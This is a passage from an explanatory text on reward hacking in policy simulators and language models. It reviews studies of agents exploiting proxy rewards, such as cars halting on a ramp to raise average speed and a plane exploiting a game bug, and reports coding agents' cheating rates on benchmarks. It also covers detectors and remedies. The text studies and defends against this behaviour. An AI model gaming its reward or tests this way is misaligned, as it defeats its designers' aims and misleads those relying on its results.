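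| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
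| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The last two columns describe what happened as the agents became more capable. Pan and colleagues made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the simulator. Larger agents usually earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases their true reward fell, abruptly in four of them. Agents behaved sensibly up to a certain size and quite differently above it. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and conclude that extrapolating a trend from smaller agents will not catch every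 failure.

Only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are generally less dangerous, and the danger must also depend on how wrong the weights are.

A proxy can look safe when only one kind of capability varies, as experiments that varied more than model size show. In the traffic simulator, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, increasing model size revealed no failure in the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

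In the diabetes case, larger agents lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. This is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first. *Correlated Proxies* later reversed the roles, using health as the true reward and a proxy based mainly on cost. The agent trained on that proxy did about eight times as badly on health as the reference strategy.

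### A pandemic without politics

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues built the pandemic simulator described in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020). In their experiments, 1,000 simulated people move each hour between homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital that can treat ten critically ill patients. The agent acts as the government, and each day it can tighten restrictions by one stage, relax them by one or leave them unchanged, on a scale from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest). It receives only test results and hospital numbers, which underestimate the spread of the virus and lag behind it.

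The original reward for each day was:

−0.4 × (critically ill − capacity) / capacity, if the hospital is over capacity

−0.1 × stage^1.5 / 4^1.5

−0.02 × number of stages changed

With 15 critically ill patients, the first term lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as two days at stage 4. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the stages arbitrary and say that policymakers would need to use real economic costs. Their agent did better than their best hand-written rule, which jumped to stage 4 after ten infections and reopened gradually from day 30 of the lockdown.

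Pan and colleagues added a political cost to the true reward but not to the proxy. The larger agent tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the agent did well on everything the proxy measured. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see little illness, which might cause unrest, and its true reward was lower.

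Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a formula for this simulator that shows how much the omission can matter. Let ρ be the fraction of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead on the previous day. If the agent tightens by one stage while ρ is below 0.005, it pays:

political cost = 10 × ((0.005 − ρ) / 0.005)²

In the same formula, a day at stage 4 costs 0.1, which gives these equivalents:

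| Infected, critically ill or dead | Political cost of tightening by one stage | Same cost in days at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 6.4 | 64 |
| 0.25 percent | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.4 percent | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 percent or more | 0 | 0 |

Moving from stage 0 to stage 1 before anyone is ill carries a penalty of about 0.03 on the first day without the political term, and about 10.03 with it. Training without the term therefore favours acting early. Because ρ includes the dead, once 0.5 percent of the population has died, tightening carries no political penalty for the rest of the run, however few people are ill.

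Some people would call the larger agent's strategy good public health policy, and they could be right. It counts as reward hacking only if public acceptance is part of the aim. This makes the case realistic for policy simulators, where a failed strategy may look reasonable to anyone who overlooks what the proxy omits.

The same omission can also cause cruder behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that kept strict restrictions in place even at low infection rates. In *Correlated Proxies*, a reference strategy that imitated hand-written rules and real governments scored −12.3 on the true reward. Agents trained on the proxy scored −29.6 (the median of five runs), and agents trained on the true reward scored −2.7.

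### Cars that never join the highway

In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars on a ramp must merge with human drivers on a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, and one proxy uses average speed instead. *Correlated Proxies* confirms that this proxy is sensible for ordinary driving, where higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

Pan and colleagues found that smaller agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger agents stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Highway cars no longer had to brake for merging traffic, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose.

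Suppose there are 30 cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 32 travel at 80 kilometres an hour. If they stop, the other 30 travel at 100, and the average speed is 30 × 100 / 32, or about 94. The proxy reward rises by 17 percent, although two cars never arrive. Their commute time grows for as long as the simulation runs, so the true reward can fall almost without limit. In *Correlated Proxies*, the true reward was about 25 times as bad as under the reference strategy.

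A modeller who had tested only a small agent would have seen polite merging and a respectable average speed.

### Proxies that correlate with the aim

Pan and colleagues checked whether these proxies were unrelated to the true reward from the start. They ran each strategy 30 times and correlated the two rewards across the runs, both for agents early in training and for the agents with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower after training but still high, even in several cases of reward hacking. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed.

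The proxy and true rewards can be positively correlated across runs of one strategy even when the strategy is bad, because the correlation mostly reflects luck. Both rewards are high in a mild outbreak and low in a severe one. Suppose an early strategy earns proxy rewards of 10, 12 and 14 in three runs and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. After training, the proxy rewards are 20, 22 and 24 and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect both times, yet training has raised the average proxy reward by 10 points and lowered the average true reward by 4. The modeller has to compare averages between strategies to detect this.

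*Correlated Proxies* measured the correlation over single states and actions instead of whole runs. It found a clear correlation under the reference strategy that broke down after training, as extremal Goodhart would suggest. The two results differ partly because they measure different things, so a report of "high correlation" means little unless it states the strategy and the unit of measurement.

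### Automatic detectors

Even if nobody can observe the true reward, a program might still detect that a strategy behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector judges an unknown strategy by comparing it with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the unknown strategy and measures at each step how differently the trusted one would have acted in the same situation. It then combines these distances into a single score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

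One of the researchers labelled each strategy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones. The percentages below give the chance that a detector scores a random problematic strategy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

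| Proxy | Pairs of strategies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 21 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Highway merge, scope | 63 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Highway merge, ontological | 112 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 27 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic, ontological | 42 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

In the pandemic simulator, the detectors vary from slightly worse than guessing to quite good. The detector that uses the range of disagreement may work best there because the agent's early tightening causes a large disagreement on a few days, which averaging over 200 days dilutes. But the same detector did worst on the scope error, and every detector scored below 60 percent at least once. Without the true reward, a modeller wouldn't know which detector to trust.

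The samples are also small. The pandemic test paired six problematic strategies with seven acceptable ones, making 42 pairs, and the detector got 37 of them (88.1 percent) right. The most worrying result is for the ontological highway error, in which the proxy made agents stop on the ramp. Anyone watching the simulation would notice this at once, but two of the three detectors did little better than chance.

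A more basic limit is that these detectors measure difference from the trusted strategy, so they can also flag an excellent new strategy when the trusted one is mediocre. A modeller can use them to decide which strategies to examine first, but a low score doesn't justify skipping the other tests.

### Do stronger agents game rewards more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as models grew. Later evidence is mixed and comes mostly from language models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but no model closed it. Honest mistakes can also cause such a gap. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend among smaller models, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8 percent of cases and models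 with 7 to 8 billion cheated in 45 to 50 percent. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, cheating rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The reward and the training settings matter as well as the agent's size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, but a badly designed reward still did more harm than good at 32 billion parameters. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model can begin to hack at very different times if the learning rate or the order of the training tasks changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. A larger agent is therefore not necessarily safer, and a small one may not show what a larger one would do.

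### A bad reward or a bad simulator

Some strange strategies come from bugs in the simulator rather than from the reward. One of Pan and colleagues' proxies in Riverraid rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible. Most large agents learned to fly skilfully and also scored well in the actual game, but some found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level. The game's clock kept running, so the halted plane survived without needing to shoot.

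If people would object to the path happening in reality exactly as the simulator shows it, as they would to cars parked on a ramp, the reward is at fault. If the path couldn't happen at all, the fault lies in the simulator or in the limits on the policy levers. Changing the reward might hide such a fault, but the next reward could make it attractive to exploit again. Both kinds of fault can occur together, as with a one-year car lifetime, which is unrealistic as a policy and would produce a result people hate.

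The Norway model has a similar weak point. Klu and colleagues note that invalid inputs can make its car stocks negative. A less extreme input might produce a plausible electric share from equations that no longer apply. SDGym normally reads a lever's limits from the model file. If the file has none, the modeller can set default limits for all levers with the same unit, but limits that suit one price may be absurd for another.

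*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates reward hacking from simulator bugs and from faults in how the program carries out actions. It suggests checking for a simulator bug by seeing whether a scripted strategy can reproduce the behaviour. In Riverraid, a few fixed commands might stall the plane, which would show that the problem doesn't depend on learning. To check for an action fault, the modeller compares what the agent chose with what the simulator executed. These can differ in SDGym because the program must convert the agent's output into a permitted setting, such as one of the six car lifetimes.

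### Signs and tests

These tests need no knowledge of the agent's inner workings. They are listed roughly in order of effort.

1. Plot the aim beside the reward throughout training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an experiment with language models, the true reward levelled off or dropped when the models began to cheat. For the car fleet, the plot should show the electric share, the number of petrol cars, the total fleet and public spending. If the aim has no variable, a rough substitute may do, such as the number of times the agent tightened restrictions while fewer than 0.5 percent of people were ill.

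2. Look for levers stuck at their limits, or jumping between them. The modeller can count the share of steps each lever spends at its highest or lowest setting. A stuck lever isn't proof of a fault, because the best subsidy may really be the largest one allowed. To find out more, the modeller can move the limit by 10 percent and train again. If the lever follows and the reward rises while the aim doesn't, the reward is probably wrong. If the new setting lies outside the data behind the model, even a better result for the aim deserves suspicion.

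3. Train agents of several sizes, for several lengths of time and with several random seeds. The warning sign is a higher reward with a worse result for the aim. Since the shift can be sudden, the largest agent in the test should be larger than the one the modeller plans to use. A fleet model runs quickly enough to make this cheap. It is also worth varying how finely the agent can set its levers and how much it can observe, as both affected the true reward in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

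4. Rerun the strategy in a second model. Kompella and colleagues tested their pandemic strategy in a town of 10,000 people and found that it still worked, which makes it less likely that the agent had exploited some quirk of a very small town. Klu and colleagues compared two simulation engines, but without any interventions, so an agent's extreme settings could still reveal a difference. Both comparisons kept the same basic equations. A model that other people built on different assumptions is a harder test. For Norway, SERAPIS would be a candidate, although its preset fleet growth would hide any strategy that adds cars. A strategy that fails in the second model may have exploited the first one. Success in both says little about the reward, since stopping on the ramp would raise the average speed in almost any traffic simulator.

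5. Have experts read the path step by step, before they see its reward. They need the lever settings and the main variables over time, because averages can hide the problem. The larger pandemic agent had low average restrictions and low average intensive care use, and only the dates showed that it had tightened the rules before the public saw a reason. The experts should also get a path from a known, acceptable strategy, without being told which is which. They may decide that a surprising choice is a good one. Kompella and colleagues' agent, for example, paused at stage 2 before reopening schools, which kept the second wave of infections under control. They suggest translating such a strategy into simple rules, which officials could question and apply more easily than a neural network.

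## Correcting a reward that fails

When experts reject an agent's strategy, the modeller can rewrite the reward formula if it clearly leaves out something the simulator computes. For example, the new formula might reward fewer petrol cars instead of a higher electric share. But people often recognise a bad strategy without being able to write down what makes it bad, and rewriting the formula after every disappointing run risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

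The simplest of the other options is to stop training early, before the result starts to get worse. A modeller can also keep the agent close to a known strategy, treat the written reward as evidence of the intended goal, correct it using people's comparisons of trajectories, or replace it with a learned one.

### Staying close to a reference strategy

People usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind, as with average speed in the traffic simulator. Building on this, *Correlated Proxies* defines a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference strategy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a strategy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference strategy.

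The definition separates reward hacking from merely mediocre results, but how it classifies a result depends on the reference. If the aim is fewer petrol cars and the reference is no change (path D), path B counts as reward hacking because it ends with 100,000 more petrol cars. B would count as an improvement over a reference that added 200,000.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the trained strategy reaches combinations of state and action that are rare under the reference strategy. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². This divides each combination's frequency under the trained strategy by its frequency under the reference, averages these ratios over everything the trained strategy does, and subtracts 1.

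Suppose the total fleet grows in 10 percent of years under the reference and in 50 percent under the trained strategy, and nothing else differs:

χ² = 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.1) − 1 = 1.78

If the fleet grew every year under the trained strategy, χ² would be 9. If the trained strategy does something the reference never does, such as cutting car lifetimes to one year, χ² is infinite.

The researchers proved that this measure limits the possible damage:

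gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Each gain is measured relative to the reference strategy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that strategy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 1.78 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 9, the lower bound would be −1, which doesn't rule out a loss. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

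### Why the penalty covers states as well as actions

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares only the actions that two strategies would choose in the same situation, so it can miss small differences whose effects build up over time. In the diabetes simulator, one strategy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, yet the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

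Small differences accumulate in the same way in the stocks of a fleet model. If a slightly lower tax adds 10,000 petrol cars a year and 5% of them are scrapped each year, the fleet has about 80,000 more petrol cars after ten years. The researchers also proved that, in general, almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a result for the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs. The penalties are the χ² versions, and higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

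| Strategy | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| Reference strategy | −12.3 | −2.3 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −12.3 | −1.3 |
| Proxy with a penalty on states | −10.7 | −2.2 |
| Proxy with a penalty on states and actions | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.7 | −0.9 |

Every penalty prevented the disaster in the first row. In the traffic simulator, the best penalty closed 84 percent of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward, though the penalty on actions did nearly as well. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty on actions did not help, and the best penalty in the table closed only 16 percent of the gap. A different measure of divergence raised this to 21 percent.

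These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers tried penalties of several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A modeller who doesn't know the true reward can't choose a penalty this way. The theory suggests a strength, but that strength depends on r, which is also unknown.

If a fleet model has no randomness, the reference strategy follows the same path every time it starts from the same point, so nearly every other strategy reaches states that the reference never visits. The modeller would have to vary the starting fleet or the oil price between runs so that the reference covers a range of states.

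### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference strategy. For any given strategy, they find which of these rewards would give it the lowest score, and they train the agent to make that lowest score as high as possible.

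This sounds like an endless search, but they found a formula for the worst case. If G is the gain in proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations as before, then:

worst-case gain in true reward = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

The new formula differs from the earlier one in the G² under the root. A strategy has to differ from the reference to earn more proxy reward, and the new formula doesn't penalise the part of the difference needed for that. In the example with a χ² of 1.78, the guaranteed gain rises only from 0.25 to 0.27. The improvement is larger when the agent changes little except what the proxy measures.

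A lower correlation r now makes training more cautious. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 1 when r is 0.7 and about 3 when r is 0.3. Liu and colleagues trained with several values of r and picked the one with the best worst-case result, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.3 for traffic. Unlike the choice of penalty in *Correlated Proxies*, this selection doesn't require the true reward. They acknowledge that there is still no principled way to choose r.

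A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights. The worst-case weights then show where a strategy is vulnerable. In the fleet model, the quantities might be the number of petrol cars removed, the public money saved and the number of households with access to a car. If the worst case put nearly all the weight on public money saved, the modeller would know that the strategy relies on spending.

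Both versions had better worst-case results than the earlier method in the pandemic and traffic simulators, as expected, since they were trained for this measure. On the actual true reward, they were competitive with the earlier method but not clearly better. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each of several correlations. The first version generally had a higher average and less variation than the earlier method. The second lost part of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from its list, such as the political cost of restrictions.

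Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's original training schedule too rarely updated the neural network that estimates how often each strategy visits a state. As a result, some agents still entered states that the reference never visits. Training the network for longer greatly reduced the problem, so a modeller who uses either method should check that the network is trained enough.

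### What past practice rules out

The reference strategy for the pandemic simulator imitated past practice, which made it realistic. But people use reinforcement learning in policy simulators largely to find policies that governments haven't tried. An agent kept close to earlier car taxes would have been very unlikely to propose Norway's later exemptions for electric cars.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes this objection in general terms. With a strong penalty, a mediocre reference limits how good the trained strategy can be, while a weak penalty lets the agent exploit the proxy again. The pandemic results fit this, since agents trained on the true reward did far better than any agent held close to the reference.

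The modeller could replace the reference with each newly trained strategy, so the agent moves away from past practice in small steps. The same paper tested this with two methods that learn or repair a reward while staying close to a reference, and updating the reference did not substantially improve either method. A reference that combines policies from several countries with proposals from a workshop might allow the agent a wider range of policies, though nobody seems to have tested that in a policy simulator.

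Despite this objection, the remedy can be useful. A ministry that wants a modest improvement on its current policy, with little risk of a bad surprise, may be content with a fifth of the possible gain, but a researcher looking for new policies needs a better reward.

### The written reward as evidence

An older idea is to treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's aim rather than as an instruction. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assumed that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and chooses one that leads to good behaviour there. The reward is therefore only weak evidence of what the designer wants in situations they never considered.

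The method starts with a set of possible aims. For each, it calculates how likely the designer would be to write this reward if that were the aim. An aim becomes more probable if the written reward would serve it well in the situations the designer had in mind. Several aims usually remain plausible, and a cautious agent avoids actions that would be terrible under any of them.

Suppose the modeller wrote the electric-share reward while thinking only of paths A (replacement) and D (no change). The real aim might be a higher share or fewer petrol cars. The share reward selects A under either aim, so we can't infer the aim from the reward. The agent then discovers path B. The table gives each path's result as a fraction of the best of the three.

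| Path | If the aim is a higher share | If the aim is fewer petrol cars | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (replacement) | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| B (addition) | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| D (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious agent chooses A, giving up a little of the share to avoid a possible failure. It would do so without new information from the modeller.

The original experiments used small grid worlds in which a robot met a kind of terrain, such as lava, that its designer had not considered. The method needs a list of possible aims that includes the real one, and a record of the situations the designer had in mind. It also assumes that the written reward works nearly perfectly in those situations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that this assumption doesn't hold in the usual test cases for reward hacking, including the pandemic and traffic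 simulators, because the proxy already fails in the simulator it was written for.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

That paper's own remedy is preference-based reward repair. It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step of the simulation, based on the state, the action and the next state. It starts at zero everywhere. The modeller trains an agent on the current reward, then runs both the trained strategy and a reference strategy. People compare paths from the two and choose the better one in each pair. The modeller then refits the network to all the choices so far and repeats the cycle.

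The method uses the standard assumption that people choose more reliably when two paths differ more:

probability of preferring path 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two paths. The probability is 50 percent when the totals are equal and 88 percent when they differ by 2.

Many corrections can fit the same choices, so the researchers added two preferences. The correction should stay near zero when the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the correction should lower the worse path's score instead of raising the better one's, because the researchers think most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too generous to some behaviour. Both preferences lose influence as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the method can still learn when this reasoning is wrong.

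The comparison with a reference strategy was essential. A rival method learned its correction by comparing the agent's own runs with one another. In a small test world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. All the robot's runs ended at the sprinkler and differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way. The method therefore learned to value those few tomatoes, and the robot never learned to visit the others.

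In the pandemic simulator, repair beat all the alternatives by a clear margin after two rounds, including learning a reward from scratch and staying close to the reference. In the traffic simulator, it matched the best alternative. The final strategies outperformed the reference in every simulator. Repair also worked for a pandemic reward whose penalty for critical illness was 20 times too small.

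The reference matters less here than for the penalties described earlier, because the agent doesn't have to stay near it. Even an untrained network with random settings worked about as well as a realistic reference. But the written reward has to contain some information about the aim. Repair failed in the tomato world when the researchers started from a random reward.

The main obstacle is the number of comparisons. Each round compared every run of the trained strategy with every run of the reference:

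| Simulator | Runs per strategy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Diabetes | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 |

At a minute per comparison, one round for the pandemic simulator would take a person 104 hours. If people judged consistently, they could instead rank all 158 runs with roughly 1,000 comparisons. The experiments used no human participants. A formula based on the true reward made all the choices, with occasional random errors, and doubling this noise made the results worse in the tomato world. Real participants may also make systematic errors, such as overlooking a harm that appears late in a path.

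A repaired reward can still fail with more training. When the researchers trained new agents for longer than they had during the repair, the pandemic and traffic results held up or improved, but the diabetes results eventually deteriorated. Anyone who extends training should therefore repeat the comparisons.

### Learning a reward without running the simulator

Repair requires training a new agent in every round, which takes a long time if the simulator is slow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this with EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which learns from the comparisons of imagined paths mentioned earlier.

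In its first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables. They collect aims people might have, discard those the simulator can't measure, and write a small program to measure each of the rest. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each measure could reach in a run.

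The second stage finds the weights. The program creates imagined paths by drawing random totals within these ranges. It searches for a pair of paths on which the rewards that fit the earlier answers differ most, gets a judgement on that pair and updates the weights. The resulting reward has the limits of any weighted sum.

When the researchers skipped this first stage and used the simulator's raw variables, the learned rewards were much worse. The pandemic simulator outputs 312 numbers at each step, and most comparisons based on them would involve differences nobody cares about.

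The obvious shortcut is to describe the aim to a language model and ask it to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3. A model that had seen the true reward wrote the most detailed descriptions, which included exchange rates, such as treating an extra percentage point of the population in critical condition as equal to a day under the strictest rules. The table shows how well the results agreed with the true reward on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (1 is perfect agreement). The last column shows the results when a language model with the same description judged the imagined paths.

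| True reward | Language model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes, health first | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes, cost first | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Language models did well when the reward was simple, such as average speed. For more complicated rewards, a detailed description often worked no better than no description. For the diabetes reward that put health first, the score was 0.16 without a description and 0.21 with the detailed one, a difference well within the margin of error. Newer models may do better, but a modeller can't assume that a language model will turn a careful description into a correct formula.

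The pandemic reward with a political cost was even harder. The language model's own rewards failed, and EARS scored 0.32 with a language model as judge, but 0.73 when the judgements came from a formula based on the true reward. The language model's judgements were therefore a large part of the problem, so human judges might do better.

There are two reasons to treat these scores with caution. The true reward can't score an imagined path directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same 500 simulator paths they later used to test the learned rewards. This probably inflates the scores that don't use a language model as judge. More importantly, the 500 paths came from agents trained on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include the strange paths that an agent trained on a learned reward might find. The researchers didn't train any agents on the learned rewards to check. A reward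 from EARS therefore still needs the tests for a finished strategy.

### Repairing the electric-share reward

Preference-based repair suits the car model because the electric share contains useful information and the simulator runs quickly. The example below replaces the neural network with simple penalties to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The reference strategy is to leave current policy unchanged, which gives path D.

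If the agent can still set the car lifetime, training it on the share leads it to choose one-year cars and mostly electric sales, the combination tested earlier. This path earns 85.2 points and shrinks the fleet from 2.1 million cars to 120,000. A panel prefers D to this path, so the correction has to subtract more than 85.2 points. A penalty of 4.5 points per 100,000 cars lost from the total fleet subtracts 89.1.

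The modeller then trains a new agent on the repaired reward, and the agent finds path B. The total fleet grows on B, so the new penalty doesn't apply and B keeps its 27.5 points. The panel again prefers D, because B adds 100,000 petrol cars. A penalty of 30 points per 100,000 petrol cars added lowers B's score to −2.5.

In the third round, the agent follows path A. The panel prefers A to D, and the reward is also higher for A, so the process stops.

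| Path | Share reward | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (replacement) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| B (addition) | 27.5 | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| C (fewer cars) | 1.9 | −25.1 | −25.1 |
| D (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year cars | 85.2 | −3.9 | −3.9 |

The agent now chooses the path the panel likes best, but the reward has a new fault. If the panel ranks the paths, from best to worst, as A, C, D, B and one-year cars, then it places C second, while the penalty for lost cars makes the reward place C last. The repair process does not reveal this because it compares only what the agent does with what the reference does, and neither follows path C. Kendall's tau for the five paths has risen from −0.4 to 0.4, which is still far from 1.

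The fault comes from using the reward to solve a problem with the levers. If the modeller removes the car-lifetime lever before training, round 1 becomes unnecessary, leaving the penalty on added petrol cars as the only correction. The reward then ranks the remaining four paths exactly as the panel does. It is therefore worth fixing the levers and the simulator before the reward.

The panel preferred D to B, but B might be worse because of the extra petrol cars, the public cost or the traffic. In the example, a person chose the petrol cars as the reason. A neural network has to infer the reason from many comparisons, and a few similar paths won't be enough. The modeller should vary the starting fleet and prices between runs, and ask the panel for reasons as well as choices.

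Finally, the process can stop too soon. If the panel cared only about removing petrol cars, C would be the best path. But once the agent follows A and the panel prefers A to D, the reward matches the panel's preference, so nothing leads the agent towards C. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a small case in which repair produces a strategy that beats the reference but isn't the best available. One remedy is to include some of the panel's favourite paths in the comparisons.

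### Which remedy suits which fault

| Fault | Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward measures the wrong quantity or too small an area, and the simulator computes the right one | Rewrite the formula by hand | A fresh check against people's ranking of paths |
| A lever has settings that nobody could bring about | Limit or remove the lever | A list of feasible settings |
| The simulator's equations fail in some states | Fix the simulator | A scripted run that reproduces the error |
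| More training makes the result worse | Stop early | An estimate of how far the reward could be from the aim |
| The reward is reliable only under ordinary policies | Penalise states that a reference strategy rarely visits | An acceptable reference and an estimate of the correlation |
| The reward may omit something, but nobody knows what | Train for the worst true reward | The same, plus tolerance for cautious results |
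| The designer wrote the reward for other circumstances | Inverse reward design | A list of possible aims and a record of those circumstances |
| The reward is informative but overrates some paths | Repair it with comparisons | Hundreds or thousands of judgements and repeated training |
| The weights are wrong or missing, and the simulator is slow | EARS | Judgements on imagined paths, then tests in the simulator |
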